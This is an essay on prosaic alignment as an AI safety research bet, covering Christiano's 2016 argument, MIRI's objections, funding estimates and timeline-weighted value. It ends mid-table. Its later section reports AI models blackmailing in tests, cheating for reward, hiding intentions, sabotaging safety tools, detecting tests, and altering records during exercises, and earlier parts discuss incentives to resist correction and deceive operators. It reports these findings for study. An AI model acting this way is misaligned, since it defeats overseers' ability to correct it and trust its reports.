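# Prosaic alignment as the shorter-horizon bet in early AI safety funding

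## Background: two kinds of alignment research and the people who paid for them

AI alignment research tries to make artificial intelligence systems pursue the goals their designers intend. The field took shape in the 2010s and is mainly concerned with systems far more capable than any that existed then, so early researchers had to decide what to study in the meantime. Some looked for a general theory of reasoning that would hold for any sufficiently capable machine. Others worked on the machine learning methods of the day, because larger versions of those methods might produce the highly capable systems they were concerned about. In November 2016 Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argued for the second approach, partly on the grounds that such systems might arrive within 10 to 20 years. Over the next five years, a small number of donors had to decide how much money to give to each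 approach.

### What "aligned" means, and how a machine learns the wrong thing

An early definition appears in *Agent Foundations for Aligning Machine Intelligence with Human Interests* (2014), by Soares and Fallenstein of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit. The paper calls a smarter-than-human system aligned if it "reliably pursues beneficial goals". Christiano later settled on a narrower definition, under which an AI is aligned with a person when it is trying to do what that person wants. An assistant that buys apples for someone who would have preferred oranges can still be aligned in this sense, because it was trying to buy what the person wanted.

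Most of the difficulty comes from how programmers now build AI. In machine learning, they choose an objective, which is a number measuring how well the program is doing, and run a procedure that adjusts the program's internal settings to improve that number. They do not write the rules the program follows. To build a program that recognises tanks, for example, they collect labelled photographs and run the procedure until the program's answers match the labels.

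The match can be misleading. *Alignment for Advanced Machine Learning Systems*, by Taylor, Yudkowsky and colleagues, retells a well-known parable in which the US army trains a program to tell pictures of Soviet tanks from pictures of American ones. The program does suspiciously well, and the researchers find that every Soviet tank was photographed in sunshine and every American one under cloud. The program has learned to sort bright pictures from dull ones. The story may be a legend, but the computer scientist Tom Dietterich told Taylor and her colleagues about a similar case in his own laboratory, where a program sorted insects by the size of the air bubbles in the microscope slides.

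Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning in which a program acts, receives a numerical reward, and becomes more likely to repeat whatever earned it. Taylor and colleagues describe a program that learns a video game with the score as its reward. If it finds a glitch that yields a very high score, it will exploit the glitch and ignore the game. A more capable program finds more glitches, so its behavior can end up further from what the designers wanted.

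### Why anyone worried in advance

A program that cheats at a video game harms nobody, and its programmers can patch the game. Soares and Fallenstein argued that the failures of very capable systems would be more harmful and harder to fix. Almost any goal is easier to reach with more resources, so almost any such system would have an incentive to take resources that people were using. It would also have an incentive to resist correction, since it would stop pursuing its current goals if people changed them. Taylor and colleagues add that a learner that can represent what its programmers believe has an incentive to hide a flaw in its objective from them. If that is right, ordinary testing is least reliable for very capable systems, where it is needed most.

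Soares and Fallenstein argued for starting work on alignment theory even though smarter-than-human AI might be decades off. They reasoned that building an aligned system requires additional theory that a misaligned one does not, and that far more people were working on capability than on this theory, so smarter-than-human AI could be built before the theory was ready. They added that researchers could not wait and hand the problem to an early advanced AI, because no one would have grounds for trusting its answer.

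Some researchers thought AI safety could be studied without invoking superintelligence. In *Concrete Problems in AI Safety* (2016), Amodei, Olah and colleagues, from Google Brain, OpenAI, Stanford and Berkeley, wrote about "accidents", meaning unintended harmful behaviour caused by a badly chosen objective or a careless learning process. They considered talk of extreme scenarios unnecessary and likely to become imprecise.

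### A theory of reasoning

Foundational researchers try to develop a deeper theory of reasoning and agency before applying it to any particular AI system. MIRI calls its version agent foundations. The largest part is highly reliable agent design, the search for a complete and principled description of how an AI should reason and decide.

Picture a box with one chute going in and two coming out. Inside, an elaborate contraption of levers and ramps sends a ball to one exit or the other. An observer who does not know which contraption the box holds can treat her doubt with ordinary probability theory. Now suppose that she has the full blueprint and has simply not had time to trace the ball's path. Write M for the blueprint and L for "the ball comes out on the left". If L follows from M, probability theory requires

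P(L | M) = 1

however many thousand steps the tracing would take. The theory assumes a reasoner who has already drawn every consequence of everything she knows, so her honest answer, perhaps one half, counts as a mistake. Soares and Fallenstein call her condition logical uncertainty. Any real machine is in it nearly all the time, whenever it works out where a plan will lead or what a piece of software will do.

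One fix is to let her give some probability to worlds that are in fact impossible, such as one where this contraption sends the ball right. She then needs a rule for which impossible worlds to admit. A natural rule is to keep any assignment of "true" and "false" to the sentences of logic until a contradiction turns up. She also needs starting probabilities, which are harder to supply. Marcus Hutter and colleagues defined a set with desirable properties in 2013, but Will Sawin and Abram Demski proved the same year that no computation can approximate it. Soares and Fallenstein listed both the choice of rule and the choice of starting probabilities as open questions.

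MIRI's research was indirectly connected to a working AI, and MIRI defended it with an analogy from chess. In 1836 Edgar Allan Poe argued that no machine could play chess, because no move follows necessarily from the position on the board. In 1950 Claude Shannon described an ideal player that searches the whole tree of possible moves. The tree is far too large for anyone to build that player, but the idea let later programmers describe what their shortcuts were approximating. MIRI wanted an equivalent idea for general intelligence.

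### A better training signal

Christiano's alternative starts from what he called prosaic artificial general intelligence (AGI). By this he meant an AI that can replicate human behaviour and that engineers build from known machine learning methods, without a new idea of how intelligence works. Prosaic alignment is research on making such a system do what its designers intend.

Training from human feedback is the plainest example. Suppose engineers want a robot to clean an office well and cannot write down what "well" means. They can show a person two recordings of the robot at work and ask which is better. From many such answers they fit a second program, a reward model, which gives each recording a score r. A common way to do the fitting assumes that

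P(the person prefers A to B) = 1 / (1 + e^(−(r(A) − r(B))))

so that equal scores mean a coin toss, and a lead of two points means about an 88% chance that the person prefers A. The engineers then train the robot by reinforcement learning, with the reward model's score as the reward.

Amodei and colleagues used a cleaning robot to show where schemes that rely on human judgment run into trouble. The robot should throw away a stray candy wrapper but put aside a stray cellphone. It could settle doubtful cases by asking the staff whether they have lost anything, but nobody wants to answer that question all day. Amodei and colleagues named the problem of getting good behaviour from infrequent human checks "scalable oversight". The robot might also cover a mess with something opaque, and a person judging from recordings could well prefer the result.

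This kind of research is attractive because engineers can try it on existing systems and see where it fails. It is unclear, however, whether a fix that works on today's systems will still work on much stronger ones. Results from foundational research would apply to a very wide range of machines if they applied at all, but no experiment available in 2016 could show that they did.

### Three agendas on one map

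*Concrete Problems in AI Safety* sits on the machine learning side. Its five problems sort by where the designers went wrong:

- They chose a bad objective. The robot knocks over a vase because nothing in its reward mentions vases (side effects), or it disables its own vision so that it sees no mess (reward hacking).
- They had a good objective that costs too much to check often (scalable oversight).
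- They had a good objective and the learning itself went badly. The robot experiments by putting a wet mop in an electrical outlet (unsafe exploration), or it carries habits from an office to a factory floor where they are dangerous (distributional shift).

Amodei and colleagues chose problems that were ready for experiments. They did not claim that current methods would lead to AGI, so their paper is related to Christiano's bet but does not depend on it.

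MIRI wrote two agendas, one for each kind of research. The 2014 agenda, by Soares and Fallenstein, is the founding document of agent foundations. The second, by Taylor and colleagues, sets out eight problems about advanced machine learning systems, several of which overlap with *Concrete Problems*. One of the eight, illustrated by the tank parable, is how to train a system to notice when its examples leave a question open, and to ask. Taylor and colleagues considered this the same technical challenge that Amodei and colleagues had called distributional shift, and they credited conversations with Christiano for some of their topics. But they set a much stricter standard, wanting guarantees of the form "After a certain period, the system makes zero significant mistakes", and they spent more of their time on directions that nobody had yet explored.

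The 2020 essay *The academic contribution to AI safety seems large* attributes about half of MIRI's research after 2016 to this second agenda, apparently pursued in case AGI turned out to be prosaic. Money given to MIRI therefore did not necessarily go to foundational research, which makes it harder to infer donors' opinions of the two strategies from whom they funded.

### The funders

Open Philanthropy, since renamed Coefficient Giving, was the largest early funder. Its money comes mainly from Cari Tuna and Dustin Moskovitz, a co-founder of Facebook and Asana, according to 80,000 Hours' *Our donors*. It gave to global health, farm animal welfare and biosecurity as well as to AI safety, and its grants were often large and spread over several years. Timelines Wiki's *Timeline of AI safety* lists grants of $30 million to OpenAI and $3.75 million to MIRI in 2017.

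Jaan Tallinn, a founding engineer of Skype, was the other big individual funder in the field. In 2017 he paid for a grants programme at the Berkeley Existential Risk Initiative, a non-profit that supports researchers. From 2019 he provided most of the money in the Survival and Flourishing Fund, which usually holds two grant rounds a year.

The Long-Term Future Fund worked on a smaller scale. It opened in 2017 as one of several funds that pool donations from supporters of effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out where money and effort do the most good. In July 2018 it gave MIRI $488,994, more than the other three recipients in that round received combined. By November 2018 it was making grants as small as $4,500, for an informal conference on AI safety, and it came to specialise in small grants to individuals.

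Individual donors, who were not bound by any institution's grantmaking process, also funded the field. In 2015 Elon Musk gave $10 million to the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit whose grants helped start many small university projects. People who had grown rich on cryptocurrency gave to MIRI in 2017, and in 2021 an anonymous cryptocurrency donor gave it $15.6 million, about four times Open Philanthropy's 2017 grant. Companies, chiefly Google DeepMind and OpenAI, also paid alignment researchers' salaries.

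### How much money there was

Farquhar's *Changes in funding in the AI safety field* (2017) is the first careful count. It added up the budgets of organisations working explicitly to reduce existential risk from machine superintelligence. The usual figure for 2019 comes from 80,000 Hours, a career-advice charity, whose *How are resources in effective altruism allocated across issues?* (2021) describes its numbers as "extremely rough". For 2020, the philosopher Toby Ord gave a range in *The Precipice*, and 80,000 Hours gave a single figure in *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe*.

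| Year | Estimated spending | Source | Basis |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2014 | $1.75 million | Farquhar | Budgets, almost all at MIRI and Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute |
| 2015 | $3.28 million | Farquhar | Budgets |
| 2016 | $6.56 million | Farquhar | Budgets of more than 50 organisations |
| 2017 | $10.5 million, or $9.09 million | Farquhar | Forecast of February 2017, and a total quoted from him later |
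| 2019 | about $40 million | 80,000 Hours | Effective altruist donors only, largely a 2017–2019 average |
| 2020 | $10–50 million | Ord | Spending on reducing AI risk |
| 2020 | about $50 million | *Preventing an AI-related catastrophe* | Spending on the worst risks from AI |

Writers who cite "$9 million in 2017" are using the lower of Farquhar's two figures. He called his 2017 data "a very loose guess", so the gap between the two figures means little.

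A good part of the jump from $9 million to $40 million in two years probably reflects different accounting methods. Farquhar tried to count money when researchers spent it, so he spread the Future of Life Institute's 2015 grants over later years, with 37% in 2016 and 31% in 2017. 80,000 Hours counted grants, averaged Open Philanthropy's over 2017 to 2019, and added a guess for everyone else. If that average includes the $30 million for OpenAI, as it presumably does, that one 2017 grant accounts for $10 million of the 2019 figure, a quarter of the total. The grant is also nearly three times the $10.5 million that Farquhar forecast for the entire field in 2017.

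The figures for company researchers also distort the totals. Farquhar priced each researcher at roughly $300,000 a year, including overheads and computing. When a lightly funded researcher left a non-profit for OpenAI, the measured cost of their work could rise about tenfold while the work stayed the same. Several people made such moves in 2016.

Scope matters at least as much, because "AI safety" in these counts includes strategy, ethics, outreach and even rationality training. *Time to spend more than 0.00001% of world GDP on human-level AI*, an undated post that reuses Farquhar's database, splits the $9 million into $5 million for technical research, across 24 projects, and $4 million for everything else. Its author would have used an even narrower definition.

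*The academic contribution to AI safety seems large*, by contrast, estimates that 84,000 to 103,000 academic computer scientists work on AI, and argues that some of their work on robustness or transparency helps with alignment whether or not they intend it to. The essay values such work at a fifth as much as deliberate alignment research. If 1% of the work of 90,000 academics were relevant, a share chosen purely for illustration, that would be equivalent to 900 researchers, or 180 after the discount. The essay could identify only 37 full-time people among contributors to the Alignment Forum, the field's main discussion site. If the share were 0.1%, the 180 would fall to 18. The comparison therefore depends on the relevant share, which nobody has measured. One commenter replied that the core problems probably need people who are aiming at them, and put the deliberate researchers' share of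 the useful work at about 70%.

The field was tiny by any of these counts. In 2020, companies were spending billions on making AI more capable. UK AISI, the British government's AI security institute, launched a single programme in 2025 that has since raised £27 million for alignment research. The disagreements between the counts still matter for judging early donors' choices, because a $1 million grant is 11% of the field by the 2017 total and 2.5% by the 2019 total.

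## The 2016 argument, step by step

Christiano published the case for prosaic alignment as a blog essay on 19 November 2016. He finished a doctorate in learning theory the following year and went on to run OpenAI's language model alignment team, according to Filan (2021). The essay is informal and its probabilities are guesses, but the argument has a clear structure:

1. There is a reasonable chance, above 10%, that people will build prosaic AGI.
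2. If they built it tomorrow, nobody would know how to make it pursue human values, and things could go very badly.
3. Building it would teach researchers little about how to align it.
4. The problem is therefore nearly as tractable now as it will be once prosaic AGI exists.
5. If AGI turns out to be of some other kind, much of the work will carry over.
6. Nobody has shown that aligning prosaic AGI is infeasible, and strong evidence that it is would itself be worth having.

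Christiano concluded that prosaic AGI should probably be the largest focus of current alignment research. He also gave extra weight to scenarios in which AI arrives early, guessing that work matters perhaps ten times as much in them.

A 10% chance alone would not justify giving a scenario the largest share of a field's effort. Work on it would also have to be unusually productive, unusually urgent, or useful in the other 90% of cases. Most of the essay argues that this work meets at least one of these conditions.

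### Why he expected trouble

Christiano's evidence that prosaic AGI was possible came mostly from the history of AI. Over the previous 30 years, learning algorithms with plenty of data and computing power had done surprisingly well compared with programs that relied on some understanding of how to think. He thought that someone forced in 1990 to write down a concrete way AGI might work could easily have put 10–20% on the methods he was now calling prosaic. The same person might have given those methods 20–40% if asked to assume that AGI needed no new ideas. Christiano made these estimates with some hindsight, since he knew by 2016 which methods had done well.

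He expected engineers to train such a system by reinforcement learning, because he thought other methods would need new ideas to exceed human performance. Reinforcement learning works best with a reward that a computer can easily calculate, such as profit, rather than "what the shareholders would want on reflection". So he imagined a decentralised autonomous organisation, a company run by software without human managers, with profit as the reward.

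This company makes widgets more cheaply than its rivals, influences government policy, and extorts or manipulates people when that is profitable. Its shareholders can collect the gains as long as they control its computers and reward signal, and the law can contain it as long as it is weak enough to police. Under those conditions, it would probably benefit people even if it reinvested all its profits. Christiano worried that such companies would become much more powerful than their owners and the police while nobody had a way to make them represent anyone's interests.

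People could agree to use only weakened systems they could control. But anyone who broke the agreement would gain an economic advantage, and if the systems were powerful enough, a few defectors could overtake everyone else. Christiano compared the situation to nuclear weapons. He thought humanity would probably cope, but he still considered the risk unacceptable because the damage could be permanent.

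Paul Christiano's pessimism was mild by the standards of the field. In *Conversation with Paul Christiano*, an August 2019 interview with AI Impacts, he guessed that alignment failures made the future about 10% worse in expectation. He put the odds that a non-trivial problem existed at about two to one, and warned that he would give different numbers if asked again.

### What building it would teach

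Christiano argued that if AGI is prosaic, researchers may already know roughly what dangerous systems will look like, which weakens the case for waiting until those systems exist to study them. When prosaic AGI arrived, researchers would learn which known method worked and how to tune it, and they would have experimental data. By definition, they would not gain a new idea of how intelligence works.

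Christiano argued that a programmer in 2016 could write code that might reach superhuman performance, given enough computing power and a lot of adjustment. Nobody could write the corresponding code for any of the leading alignment proposals, or even say which experiments to run. He saw no reason why building superhuman AI would also solve alignment. He allowed that having the AI at hand might make researchers several times more efficient, but he did not expect it to take them from having no idea how to proceed to having a solution.

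This step has a gap. The definition of prosaic AGI rules out new ideas about how intelligence works, but not surprising facts about how trained systems behave. Alignment researchers might need those facts more than they need a theory of intelligence, and might be unable to get them from weaker systems.

Christiano also considered the possibility that alignment is very easy. In that case, he argued, researchers should be able to find at least a candidate solution quickly and move on to other things.

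### The price of not knowing the design

Researchers in 2016 did not know which network designs or training procedures an AGI would use. Christiano put a limit on how much this could hurt them. Take the extreme case, where each design needs a completely different approach to alignment, so that work on the wrong design is worthless. Even then, he claimed, knowing the design in advance would speed up research by a factor of at most

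1 / p

where p is the probability of the likeliest design. Researchers who know the design can make every hour count. Researchers who do not know it can put each hour into their best guess, and the hour counts with probability p. If the best guess has a 25% chance of being right, an hour is worth a quarter as much in expectation, and the factor is 4. At 50% it is 2, and at 5% it is 20. Christiano thought that the details most likely to be critical were large choices of architecture, meaning the overall layout of the system. There are far fewer of these than there are small details, which keeps p from being tiny.

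A reader objected in the comments that the formula should use the least likely design. The reader imagined a field dividing its effort among designs in proportion to their probabilities. Once the true design is known, everyone switches to it, and the speedup is largest if few people were already working on it. Christiano answered that he was thinking of the first marginal unit of effort, which would go to the likeliest design. He granted that an unlucky researcher could have far less impact than one who had known what to work on. The reader replied that a group would still spread its effort to limit the risk, and the exchange ended in agreement.

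Both could be right. Suppose, for example, that there are six possible designs, one with a 25% chance and five with a 15% chance each, and the field has 1,000 hours to spend.

| How the field spends its hours | Expected useful hours | Speedup from knowing the design | Fewest useful hours, whichever design arrives |
|---|---|---|---|
| It knows the design | 1,000 | none | 1,000 |
| All on the likeliest design | 250 | 4 | 0 |
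| In proportion to probability | 175 | 5.7 | 150 |

The bound of 4 holds for a field that maximizes expected return. A field that wants useful work whichever design arrives must spread its effort, and then it loses more than the bound on average. Spreading can also make sense because the thousandth hour on one design is worth less than the first hour on another. The bound still holds in that case, because putting everything into the best guess already secures a share p of the full value in expectation, and a field that spreads because it expects to do better than that will lose less.

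The actual loss should be well below the bound, since work on one design usually has some value for another. If an hour on the wrong design were 40% as useful as an hour on the right one, a guess with a 25% chance of being right would yield 0.25 + 0.75 × 0.4 = 0.55 of the full value, and the loss would fall from a factor of 4 to 1.8.

However, the formula covers only the handicap of not knowing a future system's design. Someone could know the exact design and still have no copy to experiment on. Christiano had only his guess of "several times" for that second handicap, and the claim that the problem is nearly as tractable now depends heavily on that guess.

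### If AGI is not prosaic

Christiano thought work on prosaic alignment would keep much of its value even if AGI needed a new idea. AGI developers would probably still use many of the techniques that a prosaic AGI would use, and would have to deal with the problems those techniques bring. He also thought a concrete model is one of the best things to work with, even for researchers who are sure it is wrong in at least one important way.

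He was more guarded in 2019, when AI Impacts asked how he would feel if he learned that AGI would not be prosaic. He said his solution might then be totally useless, or might share subproblems with the solution people needed, and he leaned towards the second. Aligning an expert system, a program that works from rules people have written, seemed to him to involve much of the same reasoning as aligning a learning system. But he doubted that the eventual algorithm would look anything like what he could write down at the time.

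A solution may fail for a different reason when it is applied to a stronger system of the same kind. Taylor and colleagues argued in MIRI's machine learning agenda that a method is unsatisfactory in the long term if it relies on the system never discovering some fact or never thinking of some strategy. A method could pass every test on the systems of 2016 and still be unsatisfactory by this standard.

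### MIRI's objection

Some researchers, especially at MIRI, thought that aligning prosaic AGI was probably infeasible. They believed the most likely route to an aligned AI was to understand intelligence much more deeply first, and that humanity would be in serious trouble if AGI came before that understanding. If they were right, Christiano's research could fail even if most of his premises were true.

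Jessica Taylor, lead author of the machine learning agenda, wrote up the disagreement as a list of 18 intuitions, which MIRI mentioned in an early 2017 newsletter. Taylor found that the two sides agreed on a good deal. Both expected that a blind search for capable programs would find ones with values very different from human values, and that very capable programs would gather resources and deceive their operators by default. They also thought that patching one such failure usually leads to another.

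They differed on whether anyone could trust a system without understanding how it reasons. MIRI's researchers were impressed by cases where an apparently messy ability turned out to have a simple algorithm behind it. One such algorithm is minimax, which Shannon's ideal chess player uses to pick its moves, assuming that the opponent will find the best reply. Chess players can recognise it as an ideal version of their own planning. If an AI ran an ideal algorithm like this for thinking in general, its designers could explain why it took each action.

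Engineers can use machine learning to train a network to predict which mathematical statements are true. The network will have to handle logical uncertainty somehow, but the engineers will understand logical uncertainty no better than before. MIRI's researchers were suspicious of calling a system aligned when nobody could say what its reasoning consisted of.

Christiano suspected that the details of good reasoning are as messy as biology, in which case there may be no clean theory to find. He also thought that an aligned AI had to be about as capable as its unaligned competitors. Safety researchers are a small part of the AI field and cannot expect to out-invent the rest of it, so he wanted a way to take whatever methods worked best and make them safe. Taylor was somewhat optimistic about this goal, but thought that if it failed, it would probably be because finding one good AI system is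 far easier than learning to make arbitrary ones safe.

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a co-founder of MIRI, made the objection more specific in March 2018 by criticizing amplification, Christiano's plan to combine many small steps by people or models into a more capable system that could help supervise AI. MIRI's *Challenges to Christiano’s capability amplification proposal* prints Yudkowsky's criticisms with Christiano's answers in between.

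Yudkowsky argued that good parts do not guarantee a good whole. He asked the reader to imagine workers who each exist for one day, start out knowing only arithmetic, and can learn algebra by evening. They pass messages to one another, and together these messages carry out an advanced method for training neural networks that requires calculus. No worker understands the method, so none can tell whether it is serving a good purpose, and their decency cannot affect the outcome. He compared them to the man in John Searle's Chinese room, who follows rules to answer notes in Chinese without understanding the notes. If the notes are restaurant orders, the man cannot use them to get food he likes.

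Christiano agreed that a system of aligned parts can be unaligned, but answered that misalignment comes from specific pressures in the way a system is optimised. He planned to start with weak systems free of those pressures, combine them in a way that added none, and repeat. He considered it an experimental question whether small steps could add up to advanced thought without such pressures, and he suggested looking for simple tasks on which he and Yudkowsky expected different results.

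Yudkowsky's other main criticism was that some of what engineers want from an AI is hard to check, and so hard to reward in training. Suppose engineers reward an AI for writing a program that solves a Rubik's Cube. They can easily test whether the program solves the cube, but it is much harder to test whether it also does something else, such as using the computer's memory chips to send mobile phone signals.

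He thought that exact imitation of a trustworthy person would avoid this problem, because the imitation would have only the person's properties. But imitating someone exactly is harder than outperforming them. It would be easier to build a program that beats the Go master Shusaku than one whose moves a scholar could not distinguish from Shusaku's. An AI that could imitate a person exactly would therefore already be extremely powerful, and engineers would need to align it before they could use it. An inexact imitation might not avoid the problem at all.

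Christiano also thought perfect imitation was implausible. He was counting on a smarter overseer to inspect a weaker system's internal workings and spot hidden side effects, and on methods for finding situations in which a system would behave badly. He said he would consider himself largely doomed if someone convinced him that either of these was impossible.

Much of Yudkowsky's case holds even if alignment is possible, as long as it is slow or resource-intensive. He thought problems like the Rubik's Cube one could plausibly add two years to the development of a safe system, while a careless competitor skipped them. He also objected that a version of the scheme seemed to need a million times the computing power. Christiano agreed that overhead mattered, and replied that even a tenfold slowdown would almost certainly be fatal.

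Yudkowsky ended by saying that the approach did not work in its present state. Although he was the leading critic of prosaic alignment and Paul was its leading advocate, Yudkowsky recommended "throwing as much money at Paul as he says he can use", because ideas that squarely addressed any part of the problem were so rare.

### What a proof of failure would be worth

In his 2016 essay, Christiano had already given two replies to the claim that prosaic alignment was infeasible. The first was that such claims are very hard to establish, because a critic has to rule out every possible solution, including those no one has thought of. Security engineers face the same difficulty when they claim that nobody can break into a system. Christiano thought the existing arguments for infeasibility fell far short of that standard.

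Christiano's other reply was that strong evidence of infeasibility would be extremely useful. It would show that researchers could not catch up on alignment after someone built prosaic AGI, so the only protection would be an agreement not to build it. He thought AI researchers would probably need such evidence before they took an agreement seriously or moved to a different kind of AI. On this view, research on prosaic alignment is useful whether it succeeds or fails, as long as people can understand the failure.

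Wei Dai, a computer engineer who commented on Taylor's account, doubted that failure would be so informative. He thought efficient aligned AIs almost certainly exist among all possible designs, so nobody would find a fundamental reason why people cannot build one. He expected aligned systems to take longer and cost more, for many small and messy reasons. A proof that one method fails would cover only a tiny part of the possibilities, and developers could always hope another method would work.

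In a 2019 interview with AI Impacts, Christiano put the chance that researchers would completely solve the problem on paper in advance at one in three or better, and thought that MIRI's figure was close to zero. He based his estimate partly on his experience with algorithms, where many problems that one might write down are provably impossible and most of the others can be solved with one, ten or a hundred years of work. But he said that this pattern holds best for clean problems, and that a messy problem is more likely to be possible and to take a great deal of effort. If alignment is messy, Dai's prediction looks more plausible than the hope for a clear proof either way.

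In the same interview, Christiano distinguished two meanings of "infeasible." The first is that no perfect method exists for turning an arbitrarily powerful AI into an equally powerful aligned one. He would not find that especially damning, since an imperfect method might work nearly all the time. The second is that anything resembling existing techniques would certainly kill everyone. Even then, he would be less pessimistic than MIRI as long as the evidence could persuade people outside the field, because most developers do not want to build something that will destroy them. MIRI's researchers thought they already knew the problem was hard and had seen how few people they could convince. Christiano was not yet convinced himself, so he was not surprised that others weren't either.

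### How the premises have fared

The leading AI systems of 2026 are very large neural networks, trained on enormous amounts of data and then further trained by reinforcement learning. Nearly all of them descend from the transformer, an architecture that Google researchers introduced in 2017, the year after Christiano's essay. The transformer is the kind of detail that Christiano expected researchers not to know in advance. It is an efficient way to arrange a network, and it did not come with a new theory of how intelligence works. Today's systems are therefore prosaic by his definition.

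These methods have achieved a lot. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes models that work for long periods and solve difficult, open-ended problems. The March 2026 essay *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* reports that capabilities are improving exponentially, and that progress has perhaps sped up recently as AI begins to help develop AI. An estimate of "above 10%" for the chance of prosaic AGI now looks very cautious.

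The essay was less accurate about how training would begin. Christiano pictured reinforcement learning from a reward, with no way to convey human wishes to the system. Modern language models are first pretrained to predict a vast body of text, most of it written by people. They learn a good deal about what people mean and want before they receive any reward, and users can then tell them what to do in ordinary language. *Evaluating the historical value misspecification argument* discusses whether Yudkowsky and other MIRI researchers should now consider alignment easier than they once did, given that OpenAI's GPT-4 follows directions and respects moral constraints fairly well. The post stresses that MIRI never predicted that AIs would fail to *understand* human values; the harder problem was always to make a system act on them.

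Steven Byrnes, an alignment researcher, argues in *Foom & Doom 2* that it is easy to get helpful and honest behaviour from today's models because of imitation. This fits Yudkowsky's 2018 remark that imitation could avoid the usual dangers of reinforcement learning. But Yudkowsky had in mind an exact copy of a trustworthy person, and the internet is a much worse thing to imitate. When Anthropic investigated why its Claude models had resorted to blackmail in tests, it traced the behaviour to online text that portrays AI as evil and intent on self-preservation. Gulf News' *Claude blackmail threats linked to 'evil AI' narratives online, Anthropic says* reports that, according to the company, newer models no longer do this.

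Reinforcement learning has brought back something closer to Christiano's original worry. IBTimes UK's *'Its Real Goal Was to Maximise Reward'* describes a November 2025 Anthropic experiment in which a model trained in real programming environments learned to cheat for reward. It then began to hide its intentions, cooperate with malicious actors and sabotage safety tools, although nobody had trained it to do any of this. A passing score on a programming task is an easily calculated substitute for what the engineers want, much as profit was for what the imaginary company's shareholders wanted. Byrnes expects future AI to depend mainly on reinforcement learning and, as a result, to treat people as a resource to manipulate. If he is right, the good behaviour of systems that rely heavily on imitation is weak evidence of how their successors will behave.

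Current training produces intended behaviour most of the time. *The state of AI safety in four fake graphs* finds that more capable models have also been better aligned on several measures, though the improvement has not kept up with the rising stakes. OpenAI and the safety organisation Apollo Research taught two models to reason about a set of rules against deception before acting. Covert actions fell about 30-fold, but Futurism's *Coming Out of Alignment* reports that some serious failures remained. The models also often realised they were being tested, which made it harder to judge how well the training had worked.

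Failures also occur when the model has reason to think the situation is real. In September 2026 Anthropic reviewed incidents in which Claude models took misaligned actions during cybersecurity exercises. Its researchers edited the record of one run to give Claude Mythos 5 stronger signs that the setting was real. The model recognised that actual harm was more likely and still attacked. Anthropic judged the misalignment narrow, since the models kept trying to solve the exercises and never concealed evidence. In other Anthropic case studies from 2026, however, models altered records and hid a change to code.

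The premise that has held up worst is that building powerful AI would teach little about aligning it. OpenAI suspended internal access to a long-running model after the model failed in ways the company's tests had missed. Staff used those failures to design new tests, improve the training and monitor whole runs of work, then restored limited access. They could hardly have learned the same lessons from the systems of 2016. Jan Leike, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, says in Transformer's *No, alignment isn’t solved* that developers can adapt their safeguards step by step as models improve. Another researcher, Garriga-Alonso, says alignment is much easier than expected because people can fail many times and learn from their mistakes.

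More capable systems can also do some of the alignment research. In *rohinmshah's shortform*, Rohin Shah of Google DeepMind compares this to hiring, in that more work gets done but some of it may look good only because the people checking it cannot see its flaws. Christiano's essay did not list such help among the advantages of waiting.

Early work was still useful. In 2017 Christiano and colleagues trained simulated robots and game-playing programs on human comparisons, using the kind of reward model described in the background section. OpenAI later applied the same basic method to its language models. The researchers did not need to know about transformers to develop the method, which is consistent with the argument from 1/p. Christiano was right to choose machine learning as the subject, but his claim about timing has held up less well, because much of the study became easier once the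 systems existed.

None of this settles whether prosaic alignment is feasible for systems much more capable than people. Learning from failure works as long as people can see the failures and recover from them. Yudkowsky still fears there will not be enough time to learn this way before AGI. Some failures are also harder to see when a model can recognise that it is being tested.

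## How expected arrival dates change the value of research

Alignment research is only useful if people finish it before someone builds the AI it concerns, so a funder choosing between two kinds of research needs to estimate when that will be. In his 2016 essay, Christiano wrote that, if prosaic AGI is possible, there is a significant chance of broadly human-level AGI within 10 to 20 years, which means between late 2026 and late 2036. He also guessed that an hour of alignment work is perhaps 10 times more important if AI arrives within 15 years than if it arrives later.

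The window is a forecast, whereas the tenfold weight is a claim about how much a funder should focus on early arrival. If that weight is large enough, an unlikely scenario can determine where the money goes.

### Where a factor of ten could come from

Christiano said only that he based the figure on simple heuristics about diminishing returns. If AI arrives in 2060, thousands of people may have worked on alignment for decades by then, and an hour of research done in 2016 would add little to the total. If AI arrives in 2028, far fewer people will have had time to contribute, so the same hour would be a much larger share.

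Owen Cotton-Barratt, a researcher at Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute, had already built a model of this effect. Cotton-Barratt (2015), in *Allocating risk mitigation across time*, assumed that researchers have very little idea how hard the problem is. In that case, he argued, the chance of solving it in time grows roughly with the logarithm of x, the total amount of work that people do before they need the solution:

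P(solved) ≈ a + k ln x

If research has logarithmic returns, one more hour after x hours of work adds about k/x, where k is a constant. Going from 1,000 hours to 2,000 helps as much as going from 100,000 to 200,000. If ten times as much work gets done when AI arrives late as when it arrives early, an extra hour is worth a tenth as much in the late case.

Cotton-Barratt asked colleagues for their guesses, counting AI as "soon" if it came within 20 years and "later" if it came in the 50 years after that. Five of them estimated how much more work the later problem would receive in total, and answered 1.4, 5, 10, 20 and 30 times. The median matches Christiano's figure. They also thought that present work on the soon problem was somewhat better aimed, by a median factor of 1.5, because people can see its shape more clearly. The soon scenario was less likely, with a median ratio of 0.22. Multiplying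 the three gives

0.22 × 1.5 × 10 = 3.3

so extra work on the soon problem came out about three times as valuable, even though nearly everyone considered that scenario the less likely one. The guesses varied a great deal, however. Multiplying the lowest answers to each question gives about 0.12, and multiplying the highest gives about 150.

Growth rates offer a rough check on the factor of ten. Forethought's *Short Timelines Aren't Obviously Higher-Leverage* (2026), a research note, puts the historical growth of the effective altruism community at 10–25% a year. Fifteen years of growth at that rate would multiply the community's size by roughly 4 to 28.

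Christiano told AI Impacts in 2019 that he had another reason to care about early arrival. He thought alignment failure would reduce the future's value by more than his usual estimate of 10% if AI came soon. There would then be fewer hours for research, and each would address a larger risk.

### A formula and a worked example

To compare two kinds of research, a funder can add up their value over early and late arrival:

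V = p(early) × w × h(early) + p(late) × 1 × h(late)

Here p is the probability of each case and h is the chance that the research helps if that case occurs. The weight w is the value of an hour in the early case relative to an hour in the late one.

In this illustrative example, AI has a 20% chance of arriving early. Prosaic work helps in 50% of early cases and 10% of late ones, while foundational work helps in 5% of early cases and 30% of late ones. These numbers follow Christiano's view that AI is much more likely to be prosaic if it comes soon, and the common view that a deep theory needs time.

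| | Helps if AI is early | Helps if AI is late | Value with w = 1 | Value with w = 10 |
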